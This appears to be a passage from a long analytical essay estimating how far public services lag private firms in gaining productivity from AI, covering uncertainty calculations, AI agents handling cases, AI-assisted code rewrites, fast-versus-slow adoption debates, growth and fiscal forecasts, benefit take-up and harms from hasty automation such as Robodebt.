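Because the terms are multiplied together, doubling any one of them doubles the estimate. All of them are uncertain, some more than others. The table changes one term at a time and keeps the others at 60%, 26 minutes and 40%.

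| Term | Low value | Gain | High value | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff using the tool | 30% | 0.7% | 80% | 1.9% |
| Time saved per day | 10 minutes | 0.5% | 37 minutes | 2.0% |
| Saved time converted | 10% | 0.4% | 70% | 2.5% |

The estimates for the Department for Work and Pensions range from 10 to 37 minutes. The high value for conversion comes from the American clinics where doctors used about three-quarters of the time that AI scribes saved them to see extra patients. The low value is a guess for offices where nothing changes except that staff have an easier day.

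Multiplying all three low values gives 0.07%, and multiplying all three high ones gives 4.7%. That range is too wide, because all three terms are unlikely to be at their worst or best together. A better approach treats each range as covering 90% of the possibilities and works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The high value for use is 2.7 times the low one, for time 3.7 times and for conversion 7 times. The natural logarithms of those ratios are 0.98, 1.31 and 1.95. If the terms are independent, the squares of these widths add up:

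0.98² + 1.31² + 1.95² ≈ 6.5, and √6.5 ≈ 2.5

The top of the 90% range for the gain is therefore about 13 times the bottom (e to the power of 2.5, before rounding). The range runs from about 0.2% to 2%, with a middle of 0.6%. Conversion accounts for almost 60% of the uncertainty, time saved for about a quarter and use for the rest. The middle is well below the worked example's 1.4% because the example uses values towards the optimistic end of their ranges.

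The terms probably aren't independent. Organisations that officially adopt a tool seem more likely to have many users and to ask more of them, as in South Africa, which makes very low and very high results more common than if the terms were independent. A forecaster who has time to research only one term should still choose conversion, which hardly any trial has measured.

### Putting dates on the gain

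Each term changes over time, so the calculation needs one curve for use and another for conversion. Finance is a demanding private comparison for government, since both do a lot of paperwork. In August 2026, 29% of American finance workers used AI daily. The calculation assumes that daily use levels off at 80% in both sectors with r = 0.5, and that users save 26 minutes throughout. It also assumes that conversion starts at 10% and can rise to 40%, which takes five years in finance, about as long as large firms took to gain from computers.

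| Scenario | Gain passes 1% |
|---|---|
| Finance | autumn 2029 |
| Public services, conversion rising as fast as in finance | autumn 2030 |
| Public services, conversion rising half as fast | summer 2032 |
| Public services, conversion stuck at 10% | never, as it levels off near 0.5% |

On these assumptions, the lag is one year if public services differ only in take-up, and a little under three years if they also turn saved time into productivity gains more slowly. If they don't reorganise, they never catch up. The 80% ceiling on take-up is high for hospitals, where many staff have little use for a chatbot, and a lower ceiling would make the dates later.

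A forecast should give a range of dates. This means repeating the calculation with several values for each term and reporting how often the gain has passed 1% by, say, 2030 and 2035. The forecast should also report the share of runs in which the gain never arrives, because leaving those runs out and averaging the rest would make public services look faster than they are.

### When AI handles the whole case

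Minutes saved per worker is a sensible measure for a tool that helps someone write an email, but not for an AI agent that handles a claim from application to decision. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps without a person directing each one.

Mollick (2026), in *The Organizational AI Gap*, reports that executives at almost every company he speaks to describe a few teams of two or three people who have become ten to a hundred times more productive with AI. In a company of 10,000 with 20 such teams of three, each ten times as productive, those 60 people would do the work of 600, adding 5.4% to the company's capacity. The formula above would count each of them as saving 90% of the day, which comes to 54 people's time, or 0.54% of capacity, even if all of it converts. This understates the gain tenfold because the formula counts the time saved on their existing work but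 not the extra work they could do.

It is unclear whether that work exists. Mollick finds that these teams cause strain and infighting and haven't set off a company-wide boom. A benefits office with a backlog at least has a clear use for the extra capacity.

For agents the better unit is the case:

labour freed = share of staff time on cases the agent may handle × (1 − share of that time people still spend)

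Suppose simple claims take up 20% of caseworkers' time. If an agent decides them and people spend a tenth of the old time on spot checks, this frees 18% of all labour. With 40% conversion the gain is 7.2%, five times the gain from the office assistant. But if the agent gets one claim in twenty wrong, and correcting each error takes three times as long as a caseworker would have taken to decide the claim, corrections use another 15% of the time once spent on simple claims. The labour freed then falls to 15% of the total.

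Conversion should also be easier, because an agent takes whole cases out of the queue, while an assistant frees a few minutes between tasks.

Use of an AI assistant grows gradually as staff take it up, but an agent that decides claims may have no legal authority to do so until a legislature grants it, and could then take on a large share within months. If the agent would raise productivity by around 7% with such a law and by almost nothing without it, a forecaster who puts the chance of the law passing by 2030 at 30% would expect a gain of about 2% that year. Since the actual gain would be close to either zero or 7%, the forecast should give both outcomes, not just the average.

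### Why the lag could shrink

Most office staff need only a browser to use a chatbot, and they get an improved model on the day the supplier releases it. Chatbots therefore need little of the installation work that was one of the slowest steps in the spread of electronic records, but they still need approval beforehand.

Workers can also start using generative AI without waiting for their employer. Esnaashari and colleagues argue that this can bypass the barriers that held up large government programmes. In their British samples, the share of public workers using generative AI rose from 22% in 2023 to 55% in March 2025, a growth rate of about 0.7 a year or more, which is faster than among British firms. The online panel probably inflates both percentages, but this affects the growth rate less.

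AI could also help with the old systems that take up about half of British central government's technology spending. In 2026 several companies used it for rewrites of large programs that would once have been too expensive. One was Bun, a tool that runs JavaScript programs, which was moved from the programming language Zig to Rust. According to the team's figures, reported in *Bun завершил перенос с Zig на Rust* (2026), up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, some writing code and others checking or correcting it, and the work covered 535,496 lines in 11 days. It would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, and the project's leader estimated that three developers would have needed about a year.

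GitHub, which hosts software projects, moved the program behind its Copilot coding agent to more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that people reviewed the changes, which went in as 128 batches while GitHub kept releasing new versions. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, writes that nobody could have afforded a rewrite of this size before agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, reports that headlines credited one engineer and $120,000 of AI use, but that leaves out the reviewers' time.

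Both companies had a commercial interest in the result. Anthropic, which makes Claude, bought Bun in December 2025, as Bun (2026) discloses, and GitHub sells Copilot. The rewriting is still impressive, but getting the new version to users took much longer. Bun's team merged the new code on 14 May, and Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, found no stable release by 27 July. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, lists repeated missed dates up to mid-August. By then, some products, including Anthropic's own coding tool, were running on the new version, and the team had found and fixed 19 faults from the rewrite. Even so, writing the code took at most about a tenth of the time between starting and a general release.

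A government department would probably face a longer second stage. Bun could run its existing tests on the new code to check that it worked. A pension system from the 1980s may have no such tests, and some of its rules may exist only in the code, so engineers would first have to work out the correct results. If replacing such a system took five years, including one year of writing code, AI that wrote the code instantly would still leave four years of checking rules, moving records and running the old and new systems side by side. AI can help with those tasks too, but officials have to decide which of two conflicting pension calculations is lawful.

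The examples so far also come from private firms. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists Shopify, X and Discord alongside Bun and GitHub. Cheap rewriting could widen the gap for some years before governments use it.

### Why it could grow

A chatbot that drafts a letter needs only what the caseworker pastes into it, but an agent that decides the claim needs to read the applicant's record, check earnings with the tax authority, write the decision into the payment system and send the letter. In an old system, each of these steps may need a new connection, and each connection needs a data protection review. A private insurer also has old systems, but it usually owns all the records it needs to settle a claim.

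The agent also needs authority to act. An insurer's board can let software approve claims below £500 and change the limit a month later. A benefits office often can't, because the law requires an official to make the decision. If the agent wrongly refuses someone's benefit, it must be clear who is responsible for the mistake, who hears the appeal and whether the supplier pays any of the cost. An insurer whose agent makes a mistake can settle with the customer and treat the payment as a business expense.

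Suppose both sectors get a reliable agent on the same day. The insurer needs six months to connect and authorise it, while the benefits office needs three years for the connections and a change in the law. The lag would be two and a half years, several times the estimate for chatbots. The lag could therefore grow as AI moves from helping staff to doing the work, even though workers in the two sectors take up assistants at almost the same time.

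### Will AI spread slowly or fast?

The best-known argument for slow change comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect its large economic effects to take decades. They argue that inventing AI methods, building products and adopting them each have their own speed limit. In their newsletter of the same name, they divide adoption into individuals learning to use a tool and organisations or laws changing to suit it. They think the second part is much less predictable, and give the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

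Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection to claims of rapid AI adoption is that people confuse access with use. Almost a year after ChatGPT began offering models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on a given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Narayanan reported in slides for the World Bank that 40% of American adults had used generative AI in 2024, but for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

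These figures are old, and use has grown a lot since. TechSpot's *We've all been too ambitious* (2026) reports a survey in which about 49% of American adults used chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier. But the heads of AI companies have started to make a similar point. The same article reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, blames old habits for delaying the change. In November 2026, economists told Kevin Warsh, chair of the US Federal Reserve, that firms set the pace of adoption and that AI use is "wide but shallow", according to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026).

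Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep rising quickly but still think that human and organisational change will determine how soon AI has an effect. Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They want researchers to look for ways to make trials faster, which usefully corrects the assumption that such obstacles are permanent.

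The case for rapid change depends on AI improving itself. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He cites the evaluator METR, which found that Anthropic was progressing on well-defined tasks at twice the rate of a year before, mostly because of its own use of AI. He also thinks AI research resembles the parts of mathematics where AI has done best, because researchers can quickly check whether a change improved a model.

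Patel doesn't think today's AI can do most office jobs. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he said that current systems are worse than people at almost everything and can't do his video editing. His forecast is about much better systems that he expects soon, so slow progress with today's chatbots in hospitals is no evidence against it.

In a conversation with Patel and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo on 27 November, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave about a 20% chance to an explosion in AI progress that would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. They disagree mainly over whether AI could keep making itself much better with a fixed supply of computing power. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

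These dates help estimate when a tool becomes good enough, which is the starting point for both sectors, but they don't forecast take-up by sector. The lag depends largely on whether better AI removes the obstacles that only public services face. It should remove some of them. A strong agent could work out the rules in undocumented software, write most of a business case, or run a system that has no modern connections by using its screens as a person would. But some obstacles require new laws, and better AI would do little to shorten the time a parliament takes to pass them.

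If Patel is right, the lag could well be longer than the table of dates above suggests, because firms would move faster and legislatures wouldn't. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, firms will be slow too, and the lag may stay at a few years or less. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, still does not expect a single laboratory breakthrough to put everyone out of work. A forecast for public services can give the fast case Erdil's 20% weight, then use Kokotajlo's 50% to test how much the result depends on that weight.

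### What to watch

A few figures would show early which way the lag is going.

| Indicator | Latest figure | What would change the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| American workers using AI a few times a week | 21% public, 25% private (late 2025) | A gap of ten points would mean an adoption lag of more than a year |
| Users who say AI has raised what employers expect | under 20% in Britain, the EU and the US (March 2025) | A rise would suggest that managers are converting saved time |
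| British central government systems classed as outdated | 28% (2025) | A sustained fall would suggest that cheap rewriting has reached government |
| Kinds of decision that software may make without an official | varies by country and service | New laws would bring forward the gain from agents |
| Cases finished per member of staff, with and without AI | not counted in the British office trials | A randomised comparison would measure conversion directly |

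The comparison in the last row would improve the forecast most, especially if a benefits agency ran it for two years and counted only correct decisions. Changes in the law are the best early sign for agents, because a bill usually appears a year or more before anyone can use the power it grants.

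## What does the lag mean for forecasts of AI's social benefits?

A forecast of national growth can be nearly right even if it badly misjudges productivity gains in schools and hospitals. Suppose firms make up 80% of the economy and AI raises their productivity by 10% over ten years, while public services make up the other 20% and gain 6%. Productivity across the whole economy then rises by 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 6%, or 9.2%. If a lag halves the gain in public services, the total falls to 8.6%. The difference is less than a tenth of a percentage point of growth a year, too small to notice in national statistics, but patients, pupils and claimants get only half the improvement they would have had without the lag.

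### How growth forecasts treat public services

Economists usually build a national forecast this way, multiplying each sector's gain by its share of the economy and adding up the results. The gain itself comes from another multiplication. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu used four terms for the whole American economy:

gain = share of work AI could affect × share of that work worth automating × saving on labour × labour's share of costs

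According to MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, Acemoglu put these four inputs at 20%, 23%, 27% and 53.5%, which gives a gain of 0.66% over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula that year with 60%, 50%, 40% and 57%, and got 6.8%. Their inputs are at most three times Acemoglu's, but their result is about ten times as large.

Acemoglu's estimate is now mainly of historical interest because it relied on trials of models several generations old. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, doubled the share of work exposed to AI to 40% and forecast a gain of 1.5% by 2035. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, estimated gains sector by sector for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Anthropic estimated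 that current models could add 1.8 points a year to American labour productivity growth. It later cut that estimate by about half to account for how often its Claude models fail at a task, according to The Decoder. BMO, a Canadian bank, gives the revised range as 1.0 to 1.2 points. The MIT page also lists three scenarios from Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026).

| Forecast | Gain from AI | Inputs |
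|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 0.66% over ten years | one set for the whole economy |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | 6.8% over ten years | one set for the whole economy |
| Arnon, 2025 | 1.5% by 2035 | exposure by occupation, one adoption timetable |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2025 | 0.4 to 1.3 points a year (US and UK) | exposure by sector, adoption by businesses |
| Anthropic, revised in 2026 | 1.0 to 1.2 points a year | time savings by job, weighted by payroll |
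| Korinek and colleagues, 2026 | 0.7%, 3.1% or 13.4% by 2030 | one set per scenario |

The OECD and Anthropic figures are for output per hour. The others are for total factor productivity, which measures output relative to labour and capital combined and usually rises by less.

A forecast that uses a single set of inputs assumes that AI will save as much in a hospital as in a bank. By Arnon's figures, AI could automate 75.5% of tasks in office and administrative work, 29.5% in teaching, 23.1% among doctors, nurses and other health practitioners, and 15.5% among healthcare support workers. Arnon assumes that employers will eventually automate 23% of the tasks AI could automate, saving about 25% of their cost with current tools. Applied to each occupation separately, those assumptions imply savings of 4.3% of the cost of clerical work, but only 1.7% in teaching and 1.3% among health practitioners.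 A tax office therefore has much more to gain from AI than a school, and more to lose by adopting it late.

None of these forecasts includes a lag for public services. Arnon uses one adoption timetable for every exposed task, and Filippucci and colleagues project adoption from surveys of businesses, with no separate figure for health, education or government. If a hospital takes five years longer than a bank to start using the same tool, these forecasts count gains the hospital hasn't yet made.

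So far AI has produced only small productivity gains, so neither sector has missed much. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, found only a small effect of AI on national productivity growth. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) found that a few industries account for most of the recent rise in American productivity.

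### A worked example of cost disease

Suppose productivity grows by 2% a year in private firms, which make up three quarters of the economy, and by 0.5% in public services, which make up the rest. Overall productivity then grows by about 1.6% a year (0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 0.5%). After ten years, a worker in a private firm produces 21.9% more and a worker in public services 5.1% more.

Schools and hospitals compete with firms for staff, so their pay has to rise about as fast. If pay in both sectors rises by 21.9%, the cost of a lesson rises by 16% relative to everything else (1.219/1.051 = 1.16). This can happen even if the lesson is as good and the school as well run as before, because the teacher could now earn more elsewhere.

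A government can respond in several ways. The table assumes that the total workforce stays the same size.

| Government's choice | Public services after ten years | Private output after ten years | Public services' share of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services grow as fast as private output | +17% | +17% | 27.9% |
| Spending stays at the same share | +5% | +22% | 25% |
| Services stay the same size | 0% | +24% | 23.8% |

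Keeping public services growing as fast as private consumption requires extra taxes worth 2.9% of national income. Households can afford this because they still end up with 17% more of both. Without a higher tax rate, public services fall steadily behind what people can buy for themselves. With no lag, both would have grown by 22% at the existing tax rate.

The effect on total growth is much smaller. Even under the first choice, growth slows only from 1.63% to 1.58% a year by the end of the decade. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, modelled 65 American industries and also found a small drag, provided that people readily switch their spending to whatever gets cheaper or that workers and capital can move freely between industries. In the appendix, they found that stopping workers from leaving fast-improving industries for slow-improving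 ones would reduce growth, because firms would produce so much software, for example, that its price would collapse, while hospitals would be short of nurses.

The drag is larger if people can't or won't substitute cheaper products for services that improve slowly. Cheaper software, for example, doesn't replace a hip operation. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve", a phrase *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024) quotes from an earlier paper. Health and education fit that description better than most things people buy.

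### Taxes and budgets

*AI and the Economy* (2026) describes a virtuous cycle in which AI enlarges the economy, tax revenue rises, governments provide better public services, and those services make firms more productive. Each link is plausible, but the cycle also depends on what happens to the cost of the services and to the kind of income governments tax.

In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) model the European Union, where most countries tax wages more heavily than profits and fund health and education from taxes. In the main scenario, machines take over an extra 5% of tasks in firms and 2.5% in public services, and each of those tasks initially becomes 20% cheaper. The economy grows by 12%. If governments provide all the extra services that people then want, the deficit rises by nearly one percentage point of national income.

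Cost disease accounts for less than a tenth of a point of the rise, mainly because productivity in the two sectors diverges much less than in the worked example. Most of the rise comes from income shifting from wages to profits. Suppose a country taxes wages at 40% and profits at 20%, and the share of income going to wages falls from 60% to 58%. Tax revenue falls from 32% to 31.6% of national income, though the economy is larger.

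In Bastani and colleagues' model, the deficit rises even when public services automate as fast as firms, so removing the lag wouldn't be enough to balance the budget. How much governments spend matters more. In the main scenario, people would want public services to grow by 11.3%, but they could grow by only 7.3% without worsening the deficit. If governments kept services at their present size, the deficit would fall by 1.5 points. The lag matters more when AI helps staff work faster instead of replacing them. In that version of the model, the deficit rises if firms gain proportionally more than public services and falls if public services gain more.

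The outlook for the United States is more favourable. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, 2026) found that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut the annual deficit from about 6% of GDP to 2%, but that effects specific to AI could reverse more than half of that improvement. For example, better healthcare might help people live longer, which would raise public spending because they would draw pensions and medical care for more years.

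Official forecasters have so far assumed that AI will raise productivity growth only slightly. In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office included AI in its main projection for the first time, according to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. Third Way, a Washington think tank, reports that the office assumed AI would add 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. CSIS worries that the government is already counting on the gain to make up for policies that slow growth.

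### Benefits that don't need a public service

A parent who asks a free chatbot whether a child's rash needs a doctor, and learns that it doesn't, saves an afternoon, but this benefit doesn't appear in the national accounts. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) points out that productivity can also rise without improving people's collective well-being.

Benefits like the parent's don't have to wait for anyone to buy or approve anything, and they have spread quickly. Arnon cites a late-2024 survey in which 33.7% of American adults used generative AI outside work and 26.4% of workers used it on the job. Chatterji and colleagues (2025) found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that by mid-2025 more than 70% of messages from ordinary subscribers and free users were unrelated to work. About one message in ten asked for tutoring or teaching, and about one in twenty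 concerned health, fitness, beauty or personal care.

It is harder to say how much good this does. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues gave nearly 1,300 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek care. Given the full description, the AI models on their own named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than a comparison group using whatever they normally would at home. Some left out important symptoms, and some ignored the right answer when they got it. Today's models are much better than those in the study and may ask better questions, but a patient still has to describe the symptoms and act on the advice.

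Studying at home with an AI tutor has a similar weakness, because these tutors have helped most when a teacher organised their use.

These benefits also stop where an institution has to act. A chatbot can recognise the signs of bowel cancer but can't perform a colonoscopy, and if it sends more worried people to a hospital with no spare appointments, the queue gets longer. The lag in hospitals therefore limits how much home use can improve health, at least for people who turn out to be ill.

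### Amodei's forecast for medicine

The best-known forecast of large health gains from AI is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He thinks millions of copies of an AI that is better than Nobel prizewinners in most fields could make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years. By then he expects medicine to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, eliminate most cancer and perhaps double the human lifespan.

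Amodei lists several limits that more intelligence can't simply remove: experiments on cells and animals take time, data may not exist, some systems are too complex to predict, and laws and the need for people's consent restrict what researchers can do. He expects these limits to slow progress a lot at first, then less as AI finds ways around them.

His main argument about clinical trials is that they are slow largely because most drugs don't work very well. The statistics support him, because the number of patients a trial needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect, so a drug with twice the effect needs only a quarter as many patients. COVID vaccines got through trials in under a year partly because they worked so well.

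But trials for slow diseases can take a long time even when the drug is strong. To find out whether a pill prevents Alzheimer's, researchers have to wait for people on the placebo to develop it, unless a blood test or scan can reliably stand in for the disease. COVID was a special case, because infections were common and governments paid for factories before they knew whether the vaccines worked. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises work by the economist Charles Jones on such "weak links", the hard-to-improve steps that hold back growth when AI automates the rest.

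Slow clinical trials delay benefits but don't necessarily reduce them. Suppose a new drug takes five years to discover, seven to test and two to reach most patients, 14 in all. If AI cuts discovery to six months, the drug reaches most patients after nine and a half years, about a third sooner. If AI also finds ten times as many good drugs, they all arrive in that same time, as long as there are enough hospitals and volunteers to test them. Amodei's forecast could then be right about how much medicine improves but several years too early about when patients benefit.

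Amodei has less to say about delivery in rich countries. New drugs are easier to adopt than electronic records because a doctor can prescribe a pill without reorganising the clinic. Even so, the World Health Organization estimates that only about one in five adults with high blood pressure has it under control, although the drugs are cheap and decades old. Patients have to get a diagnosis, afford the pills and keep taking them for years. Amodei is more cautious about poor countries. He is more confident that AI can invent new treatments than that it can overcome weak institutions there.

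### Who loses from delay

People who can pay can often avoid a slow public service by hiring a tutor or going to a private clinic, while others have to wait. The ten-year example of cost disease can be used to roughly estimate the difference. Suppose one household has £20,000 to spend and another has £80,000, and each uses public services worth £10,000 a year. If private incomes rise by 22% and public services by 5%, the combined value of spending money and services rises by 16% for the poorer household and 20% for the richer one. Both would have gained 22% without the lag, so it reduces the poorer household's gain by about six percentage points and the richer one's by about two.

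Eligible Americans miss out on more than $140 billion in federal benefits every year, partly because of paperwork, eligibility checks and renewals, according to Georgetown University's Beeck Center in *Governments Are Counting AI Tools. They Should Be Measuring Public Value* (2026), which takes the figure from the Government Accountability Office. AI is good at filling in forms and explaining rules. In his essay, Amodei imagines an AI whose job is to get people everything the government legally owes them.

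If such a tool got a quarter of the money to the people entitled to it, they would receive $35 billion a year, and a three-year delay would cost them $105 billion. Almost none of that would appear in a forecast of growth, because paying a benefit moves money from taxpayers to claimants without producing anything. The gain in welfare could still be large, because an extra $1,000 raises the income of a household on $20,000 by 5%, while a household on $100,000 would need $5,000 for the same percentage increase.

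The Beeck Center argues that governments have used much of their AI for purposes other than improving public services. American federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in 2025, up from 1,757 the year before. About half of recent uses are for internal functions such as finance, human resources and buildings, and many others are for detecting fraud or choosing whom to audit. The agency that runs Medicare has about 250 AI models and 500 staff reviewing four to five million claims a day. The Internal Revenue Service had 126 active uses, including models for selecting tax returns to audit.

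This is better evidence that agencies use AI for their own administration than that they prefer catching fraud to widening access. A list of uses doesn't show how much each one costs or how many people it affects, and the Beeck Center doesn't count the uses that help people claim. But agencies have a financial reason to prefer fraud detection, because stopping fraud saves them money while paying out unclaimed benefits adds to their spending. An agency under pressure to cut spending may therefore choose fraud detection even if it doesn't intend to discourage claimants.

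Wisconsin took the other approach. Its licensing department used AI to shorten the wait for the licences that nurses, contractors and cosmetologists need to work. It issued 35% more licences in 2023 and 2024 than in any earlier two-year period, and people who started work sooner earned an estimated $54 million in extra wages. There was no comparison group, so other changes at the department may explain part of the rise. Delays in a public office can also hold back private firms, since a hospital can't employ a nurse who is still waiting for a licence.

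### When delay prevents harm

Some delays are worthwhile. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, repeatedly refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe, because she wanted better evidence that it was safe. The drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide, but fewer than 20 known cases were in the United States.

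Hasty automation has also harmed people who rely on benefits. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to accuse claimants of fraud, often without a person checking. The penalty could be four times the disputed sum. The state later reviewed more than 22,000 of these cases and found that 93% of the accusations were wrong.

Australia's Robodebt scheme spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over the year and demanded money back from anyone who then seemed to have earned too much while on benefits. A student who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and claimed benefits for the other six would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including while out of work. The government wrongly recovered about A$750 million from some 380,000 people before it abandoned the method in 2019.

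Neither system used generative AI, and a better model might have avoided both mistakes. Both cases still show why a benefits agency should test a tool more carefully than a shop does. One fault affects every claimant at once, and many of them can't afford a lawyer. Both systems also looked for overpayments, so their errors took money from people with little to spare. A tool that looks for people who have missed out on a benefit can make mistakes too, but if it wrongly suggests that someone apply, that person fills in an unnecessary form and the agency spends a few minutes on it.

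How long to wait depends on the size of the possible harm. Suppose a tool would speed up a million claims a year, and the faster service is worth £100 to each claimant, or £100 million in total. There is a one in five chance that the tool has a hidden fault that would wrongly cost 5% of claimants £5,000 each in the first year. That would be a loss of £250 million, so the expected loss is £50 million. Testing the tool for three months before launch gives up about £20 million of expected benefit, which is worthwhile if it would catch most such faults. Waiting three years gives up about £240 million, nearly five times the expected loss that the wait could prevent.
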